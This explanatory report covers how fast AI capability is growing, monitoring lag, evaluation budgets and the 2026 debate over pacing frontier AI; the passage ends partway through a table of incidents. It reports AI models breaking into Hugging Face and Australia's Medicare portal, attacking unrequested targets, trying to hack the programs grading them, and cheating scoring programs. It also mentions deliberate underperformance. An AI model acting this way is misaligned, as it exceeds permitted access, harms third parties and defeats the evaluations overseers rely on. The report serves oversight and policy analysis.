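# Setting a safe pace for AI scaling and deployment when monitoring lags and baselines drift

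## What it means to set a pace for AI

Setting a pace for AI means deciding how fast AI models may become more capable and how fast people may put them to use. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face both decisions every few months, usually under pressure from one another. Governments can take part through law or treaty. The decisions are hard because evidence that a model is dangerous often emerges after the model is already in use, and because people tend to relax the standard for the next model when the last one caused no visible trouble.

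### Two rates

The scaling rate is how fast a developer's most capable model improves over time. The deployment rate is how fast a model gains users, running copies, tools and permissions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they now write most of the code at major AI companies. Their gain in skill is an example of scaling, and their growing share of the work is an example of deployment. At Anthropic, that share had reached 80 percent by 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Models can write that much of the code only if the company lets them read and change it and runs enough copies to do the work.

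Either rate can change without the other. A company can multiply the users of an unchanged model, or it can keep a much stronger model in the laboratory with no public users. A model with no public users can still do harm. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skill, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of them was an unreleased model more capable than anything OpenAI had on sale. The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access and searched for the test's solutions. Tools and a route to the network were enough for them to do harm, so the date of public release is a poor marker of when exposure to a model begins.

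### The decision as a loop

Whoever sets the pace for AI repeats the same steps. They measure what a model can do and what harm it has caused, then compare the results with a baseline, which is the level of risk, capability or safeguards against which they judge a new model. Next, they decide whether to go ahead, add restrictions or hold back. Acting on that decision changes the model or its use, so they have to measure again.

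Monitoring lag is the time between a dangerous change in a system or its use and the moment decision-makers can act on knowledge of it. Most of the lag comes from measurement, because tests take time to run and some harms take time to surface. Slow decisions add more. Baseline drift is a gradual shift towards more risk in the baseline used for comparison, without an explicit decision or new evidence that justifies it. Two constructed examples give a sense of the sizes involved.

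Suppose that capability doubles every four months, in line with several measurements from 2026, and that a manager's figures are three months old. Three months is three quarters of the doubling time, so capability is now 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times the reported level. If the manager takes another month to act, it will be twice the reported level, even though the tests were accurate when they were run.

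Suppose a company accepts each new release as long as it is no more than 25 percent riskier than the one before. Four releases in a row that each reach that limit carry 1.25, 1.56, 1.95 and 2.44 times the original risk. Anyone who had proposed going straight to the fourth release would have had to defend that last figure, and might well have failed. When the company approves the releases one at a time, nobody has to defend the total increase, because each release is compared only with the one approved before it.

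The gap from lag closes if progress stops long enough for the measurements to catch up, but drift remains until somebody restores the original standard. The two errors can also compound. If risk rose in proportion to capability (a strong assumption, made here only for the arithmetic) and the company assessed its fourth release on three-month-old figures, the real risk would be about four times the starting level.

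### Why self-improvement makes lag more costly

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems. In its full form, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term for this full form and says "we are not there yet". By September, Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement had started to happen across the industry, but he was using the term in a weaker sense, for AI's growing role in building the next generation. The two claims are compatible, but a reader who misses the change in meaning will think AI advanced a great deal between June and September.

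Even the weaker form can make the effect of lag worse. If AI assistance cut the doubling time in the example above from four months to two, the same three-month-old figures would understate capability by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.7. A manager could still correct for that if growth was steady and its rate known. But self-improvement could make that correction unreliable too, because each generation may speed up work on the next. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, the second two and the third one. After seven months capability would have risen eightfold, while someone who extrapolated from the first doubling would have expected a factor of about 3.4.

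Extrapolation also does not address the possibility that a model with an undetected flaw may help to build its successor before anyone finds the flaw. Withdrawing the first model would then no longer remove the problem. Anthropic similarly concludes that if systems can fully build their successors, how people secure them, monitor them and shape their behaviour will become much more important.

### How the question became practical in 2026

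Calls to pause or slow AI go back at least to 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to deceive or act coherently in the world, and researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. In 2026, people who build the most capable ("frontier") models began to ask for a slower pace themselves, or at least for the means to impose one.

In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions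 that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. One version of the site lists 1,171 names, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

The signatories ask for mechanisms that could slow AI development, but they do not say when to use them and agree on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google, as The Decoder reports, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders take the danger seriously, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

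Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He shows no calculation behind the 6 to 12 month estimate.

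His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states, especially China. Pacing in his sense "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He believes that if researchers spent even an extra year or two on alignment (making models reliably pursue what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability, it could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that letting outsiders check the company's conduct is a serious measure but does not slow the company down, and that every part of the plan that would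 slow development depends on others.

Rival executives quickly agreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled support, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Donald Trump disagreed, telling reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins" and that unnamed "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never materialise, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The next day he called the warnings a "hoax". Beijing also objected. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Castillo and Chan (2026), *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI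 development*.

Neither reaction settled the question. By November, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China and, in a voluntary accord, endorsed measures similar to embedded evaluators.

### Objections to slowing down

Trump's first objection was competition with China, and its strength depends on how far ahead the United States is. For example, a leader six months ahead that ran at half speed for a year would end the year level with a rival that kept to full speed. Amodei replies that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage, and he wants to protect the lead meanwhile by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Castillo and Chan note that by some measures Chinese models are already just as capable as American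 ones. By those measures, the United States has no lead to give up, and a slowdown would have to be mutual from the start.

The chip restrictions make a mutual slowdown harder to get. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" packed with provisions to contain China, as The Korea Times reported in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article, examines the same tension using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, both players pause, both race, both would pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a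 prize at all. The article places Amodei's plan in the situation where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In the model, cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end that situation, which ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more.

A four-parameter model is too simple to settle what Beijing would do, but it shows that the answer depends on how much Chinese leaders themselves fear losing control of AI. There is some sign that they worry about AI's risks. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as claimed. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", since nobody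 has specified which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be or how long it would last.

Delay also does harm, and Amodei explains this as well as any critic. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A year at half speed would delay every cure that depends on more capable models by about six months, and people would die in that time. Trump makes the economic argument against delay, writing "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" in posts that MeriTalk quotes in *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Scaling and deployment can be paced separately, so hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models even if scaling slowed. How much this would reduce the harm depends on how many of the benefits need stronger models than today's,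 which nobody knows.

Others object that pacing does not slow AI development enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the only safe course is to stop the car. He later thought 85 a fairer figure than 50, after Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve their successors. The comparison is apt if the precipice is close and comes without warning, but if there are warnings, a lower speed leaves more time to act on them.

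The remaining doubts are about whether anyone can set a pace for the field at all, and some of them concern trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the company winning it, which is preparing a stock market listing, should help write the rules. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspects an attempt to shut out newer rivals, and adds that a company frightened by its own models needs nobody's permission to slow down. His second point is hard to answer for steps a company can take alone, but it is weaker against the signatories' complaint that a company slowing down alone falls behind without slowing the field.

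Verification is the more technical worry. Amodei uses the Cold War treaties that capped missiles as his precedent. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. On this view, the better guide is the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Inspectors inside the companies would see more than satellites do, but only in countries that admit them. They would also need a measurement to check, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

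## Estimating how fast capability is growing

Lambert has a point about the frontier, where the best-known measure of AI progress is close to the top of its range and its newest values are little better than lower bounds. But the rate of growth is easier to estimate than the current level, and anyone setting a pace needs the rate first. Estimates of the rate still differ by a factor of two or more, mostly because analysts fit trends to different periods and kinds of task.

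### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's capability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, though many readers take it to mean how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

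*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from picking out a script file in a few seconds to projects that take 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

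Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every run as a success or a failure. The next step fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each model's results. It can be written in terms of the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50 percent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 would succeed on 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks, and its 80 percent horizon would be 12 minutes. That fivefold gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones.

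Finally, the researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They doubled every 207 days (95 percent confidence interval: 166 to 240), and the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than any single point on it. A batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together, which raises the line without changing its slope. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by varying how the analysis treats human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by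 a factor of 2.3 either way. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

To predict when its models will reach a given horizon, a company needs to know their current horizon as well as how fast it is growing. If its estimate of the current horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, the predicted date would be off by about five months at 131 days per doubling.

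### How the window changes the answer

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the capabilities of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks, keeping its old estimates for the earliest models. It published doubling times for three periods. The growth factors below are calculated from those doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
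| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.2 times | 17 times |

All three figures come from the same data. The longest window averages over years when companies trained models quite differently, so it responds slowly if growth has sped up. The shortest window is the most current but includes the fewest models. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023, and none for the period since 2024.

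The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and the trend line became steeper. The slope is therefore robust to different analyses of the same tasks, but less robust to a change of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

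Time horizons may also overstate how fast capability grew in 2023 and 2024. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, was near the start of that range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, was past the end of it.

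Growth stayed fast beyond the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart, had horizons of 60 and 320 minutes, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. Two points with wide error bars are weak evidence of a trend, but they do suggest that the easy stretch doesn't explain all of the acceleration.

### Where the measurements run out

The method needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. If a model completes nearly everything, the point where its success rate drops to half lies beyond the data, so the estimate relies on extrapolation. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of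 the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

The January task set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. METR (2026) called the set "now nearly saturated" in its February progress report. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut equals about six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling, which is small compared with the other errors.

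How cheating is scored makes a much bigger difference to the estimates. Some models exploit flaws in a task's scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR's reviewers have to decide how to count those runs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling, so a trend fitted through such a point is not very reliable.

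METR released a harder set of tests on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's account. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Longer tasks therefore raise the limit of what can be measured on work that a program can check, but work that needs judgement is a separate case,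 where progress is slower.

### Two other trends

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports that about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon among the models METR tested. At that ratio, 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, or grows about 2.6 times in six months. This matches METR's figure since 2023, but the two are not independent, because the ratio comes from METR's horizons. The index has the advantage of covering more than software.

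The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete unaided. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months and later shortened that to 4.7 months, but new models then exceeded both trends. Over six months, the original estimate predicts growth by a factor of 1.7 and the revised one by a factor of 2.4. Both forecasts would have been too low, and hacking is the field where OpenAI's models caused real damage in July.

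### Whether progress is accelerating

Amodei's claim that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer depended partly on models that outsiders could not test. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that the pace on well-defined tasks has doubled, but thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

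That uncertainty already matters for deciding when Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's range runs from well below that threshold to well above it.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much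 of the acceleration. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training its models on more computation. Both leave the exact share due to AI uncertain. METR gave little weight to an informal staff poll in which users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive.

The shape of the change is also in dispute. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data on public models alone fit a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), informally refitted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. Planners need to correct for jumps and faster growth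 differently, because a jump raises a forecast's starting level once, while faster growth raises the forecast by more for each additional month ahead.

Epoch AI also looked for acceleration and found it on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, but it had too little early data to be sure. Companies can most easily train models by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) where a program can check the answer, so Epoch cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

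Naam argues that the famous charts do not describe real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks inside their own companies, he estimates the 80 percent horizon there at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Estimates derived from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR's horizons mostly reflect the time taken by people new to the task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. Even adjusting for an 18-fold difference would leave the Epoch-based estimates about twice as long as Naam's.

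Naam also says that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Progress looks faster in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), where estimated success rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

A rough calculation shows how both can be right. If METR's type of curve is drawn through OpenAI's figures, with each band of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, the 50 percent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on only two bands, and the 80 percent values lie well outside them. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the calculation suggests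 that OpenAI's agents gained much more on long tasks than in reliability on short ones.

*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote after Mythos appeared on METR's chart, is also mainly concerned with reliability. Marcus argues that succeeding half the time is a low bar, that the chart covers only software, and that Mythos was not far off trend on the broader Epoch index. Kwa and colleagues found similar doubling times at 50 and 80 percent success, which suggests that the choice of threshold affects the measured level of capability much more than its growth rate, at least on benchmark tasks. How much reliability matters also depends on the danger. A business needs dependable work, but an attacker who can try many times may need only one success. Retrying doesn't always help, though. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always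 succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or threaten society, because its tasks are contrived and its human testers are a small, biased group. METR's own results support his criticism of the tasks, since models do worse on messier work. But Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on messier and cleaner tasks, so the benchmark may still be a usable guide to how fast real-world ability is growing, even if it is a poor guide to the current level.

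The evidence for acceleration is therefore good for tasks that a program can check and weak for other tasks. Much of hacking can be checked this way, because an attempt to break into a machine either works or fails. A company worried about self-improvement has to track these tasks as well as ones that a program can't check, such as choosing which research to pursue.

### Smooth progress on an uneven calendar

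Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan is based on what it calls approximate continuity, the assumption that general capability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computation and research effort grow smoothly. If that holds, developers can test safeguards on today's models and expect the lessons to carry over to slightly stronger ones. However, the assumption is about growth relative to inputs, so it leaves open how quickly capability grows in calendar time.

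Suppose that capability doubles with every unit of research effort, and that people supply one unit every four months. If AI assistance then brings the supply to one unit every two months, a graph of capability against effort keeps the same slope, but a graph against dates becomes twice as steep. A forecast extrapolated from dates would be too low, while one extrapolated from effort would still hold. A jump like the one some see at Mythos would contradict the assumed relationship between effort and capability only if it were larger than the increase in inputs would explain.

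In practice, developers need an input they can count. Training computation alone is not enough, because METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated without faster growth in training computation. Effective compute adjusts training computation for improvements in algorithms, whether people or AI systems found them, but developers have to estimate that adjustment. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity after initial training has improved over time and proposed using it to set a pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Unlike a benchmark, it does not run out of hard tasks, but it does not show whether a model can break into a server.

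### Choosing a rate to plan on

No single figure above is safe to plan on, so a developer needs several measures over several time windows. At least one measure should test abilities close to the danger in question and include tasks that the newest models still fail. The developer should treat values above a test's ceiling as lower bounds and include unreleased models wherever it has the data. This gives a range of growth factors for the period ahead, from which the developer picks one and records why.

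Suppose a company is planning six months ahead for its models' hacking ability. For that period, METR's windows give growth factors of 1.9, 2.6 and 4.2, the Epoch index gives about 2.6, and OpenAI's internal tasks, with a five-month doubling time, give 2.3. The UK institute's trends give 1.7 and 2.4, but the company treats both as too low because new models have already exceeded them. It also adds a stress case, in which its models' horizons previously doubled every 131 days and progress has since sped up by METR's factor of 1.9. The doubling time would then be 69 days, and horizons would grow by a factor of 6.3 in six months.

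The company might plan on 4.2 times for hacking, because the evidence of acceleration is strongest where success is easy to check, and forecasts of hacking ability have so far predicted growth that was too slow. Overestimating growth would cause some unnecessary delay, while underestimating it could leave a dangerous model without adequate defences. For an ability that depends on judgement, the company could defend 2.6 times on the evidence so far. Turning either figure into a trigger for action is a separate calculation, but the company should write down its choice and its reason before the next model's results arrive, so that it doesn't later switch to a window with slower growth because the faster estimate is inconvenient.

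## Measuring how late warnings arrive

A company that has chosen a growth rate to plan on also needs to know how late its warnings arrive. Researchers have simulated the part of the delay that comes from testing. The delay in noticing and reporting harm can be measured directly, because enough dates are known from the 2026 incidents.

### Splitting the delay into parts

A remedy for one cause of monitoring lag may do nothing for the others, so it helps to time each part separately.

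| Part | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a model can do | The model gains an ability | Testers find a way to bring it out |
| Running the tests | Testers start work | Decision-makers have the result |
| Noticing harm in use | Harm occurs | Somebody notices it |
| Tracing the harm | Somebody notices it | Investigators identify the model responsible |
| Reporting | The developer knows | The people affected, or a regulator, read the report |
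| Responding | They read the report | A fix or restriction takes effect |

The parts of monitoring lag can overlap or change order. A developer that finds the harm in its own records usually knows at once which model caused it, but a victim may notice an attack well before anyone can say who was behind it. The lag ends once decision-makers can act, so it doesn't include the time they take to respond.

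Testing alone can take months; METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Tests can also finish on time but miss an ability because nobody could afford tasks hard enough to reveal it.

### How a small budget delays detection

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates underfunded evaluators who test the newest model every three months from 2025 to 2030. They try to detect when models pass a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, which is about twelve days around the clock, or more than seven 40-hour weeks. (Copies that lose the superscript give this as 220 seconds.)

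Bova's simulation first forecasts the ability of future models from the trend that Kwa and colleagues found, in which horizons double about every seven months. It gives each future model a logistic success curve centred on its predicted horizon. The steepness of these curves varied a lot among real models, but Bova fixes it at the average for simplicity.

He then finds that, in the same data, a test task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run on a model, after adjusting for failed attempts, which tend to be cheaper.

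A full test, which Bova calls the gold standard, covers everything from tasks the model completes 90 percent of the time to tasks it completes 10 percent of the time, with equally many tasks for each doubling of length. Evaluators who cannot pay for all of it drop the hardest tasks first. If S and L are the shortest and longest tasks in the full test, and q is the fraction of the full budget they have, his equations reduce to a simple formula for the longest task they can afford:

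longest affordable task = q × L + (1 − q) × S

With a steepness (β) of 0.86, as in the earlier example of a success curve, the full test includes tasks from about a thirteenth of the model's horizon to 13 times its horizon. Half the budget still pays for tasks up to 6.5 times the horizon, and a tenth pays for tasks up to 1.4 times the horizon. A twentieth pays only for tasks shorter than the horizon. The longest tasks account for most of the cost, so evaluators can lose much of their budget and still test tasks as long as the horizon.

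Finally, the simulated model attempts the affordable tasks, and Bova scores the results using both METR's logistic estimate of the 50 percent horizon and a weighted score meant to resemble the usual practice of reporting the share of a benchmark that a model has solved. The weighted score multiplies the success rate at each difficulty level by a weight that rises with difficulty, then adds up the products. A model exactly at the danger threshold would score about 62.5 on the full test, so that score is the alarm level.

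Across many simulated runs, the logistic estimate detected the crossing on time even under large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. As the budget shrank, its warnings came late, and in a growing share of runs it gave none before 2030.

Suppose a test has five levels of difficulty, weighted 1 to 5, and a model at the danger threshold completes 90, 75, 50, 25 and 10 percent of the tasks at levels 1 to 5. Its weighted score is 5.4, so the evaluators set their alarm there. A budget cut then removes levels 4 and 5. The same model now scores 3.9, and the alarm doesn't sound until a later model completes about 84 percent of the level 3 tasks. If tasks take four times as long at each level as at the one below, and the length of task that models can complete half the time doubles every seven months, the alarm comes nearly two years late. If the cut also removes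 level 3, even a perfect model scores only 3, so the alarm never sounds. A logistic curve fitted to the original model's results on levels 1 to 3 would still correctly place the 50 percent point at level 3.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation favors the logistic estimate because the simulated models' success rates follow a logistic curve, as the estimate assumes. Real models follow the curve less closely, and the easy stretch that Fithian found is one departure from it. METR's very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 also shows how imprecise an estimate becomes when few tasks are hard enough. An evaluator who follows Bova's advice and adopts the logistic method would still want some very hard tasks, if only to check that success rates follow the curve.

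Bova's costs cover only running the model. He suggests adding research time, staff budgets and the time available before release. He also suggests measuring how much less researchers underestimate a model's ability as they spend longer trying to elicit it, and would extend the method to risks that need more than one score. The simulation does not include models that cheat or deliberately underperform, or harm that people notice only after release.

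The assumed pace is also slow by 2026 standards. OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, was about 7.3 doublings short of the threshold. Models would reach it in a little over four years at seven months per doubling, but in only about 2.6 years at 131 days per doubling. Capability would also grow more between quarterly tests, by about 2 times at METR's fastest rate compared with about 1.3 times at Bova's.

### When a missing test hides the crossing

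*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes an earlier model in which evaluators have no curve to rely on and know only the highest level of danger that any test has revealed so far. The model assumes that danger rises along a single scale from 0 to 10, by one level per time step, and that tests give no false alarms. Each stretch of the scale has a detection rate, k, which is higher where there are more or better tests. The chance that the tests along a stretch of length s reveal nothing is e^(−k × s).

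The researchers put the danger threshold at level 5 and compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The stronger set detects the crossing after 0.5 time steps on average. The weaker set takes 1.5 and misses just under 10 percent of crossings. The researchers then cut the detection rate above level 6 to 0.1 for both sets, to represent a case where nobody funded harder tests. With this change, the stronger set misses about 10 percent of crossings and the weaker set misses 40 percent. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results. For the weaker set, one level at 0.5 and four levels at 0.1 give a miss probability of e^(−0.9), or 41 percent.

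The weaker set's average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 after the cut. The average includes only crossings that the tests detect, and many that they would have detected late now go undetected. A laboratory could therefore cut its hardest tests and report faster detection. Bova's 2025 simulation also defines lag only for detected crossings, so in both models the lag means little unless it is reported with the share of crossings missed.

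Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed testing budget between capabilities close to the current frontier and those beyond level 6. If evaluators test only beyond level 6, the lag grows by about one step and they see little of the approach to the threshold, so they may be unprepared when it comes. If they test only close to the frontier, their underestimates build up over time. The paper also simulates competition eroding the budget. In the simulation, early funding keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but then models outgrow the tests and the error rises sharply just past the threshold, when people may believe they understand the danger well.

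All these numbers are illustrative, and the researchers concede that they cannot calculate real detection rates from published evaluations. But the problem they describe does occur in practice. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, it had far fewer resources than the level labeled conservative in its own example protocol.

In both models, a measure limited by the hardest test in use will lag when money is short. The models differ on whether easier tests can make up for that lag. They can if evaluators know how long each task takes people and success rates fall predictably as tasks get longer. That is a reasonable assumption for software tasks, but a poor one for abilities that nobody has measured by task length.

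### Delays in the incidents of 2026

Once models are causing harm, dates can replace simulations. The table shows how long it took for outsiders to learn of five incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the government | 83 days |
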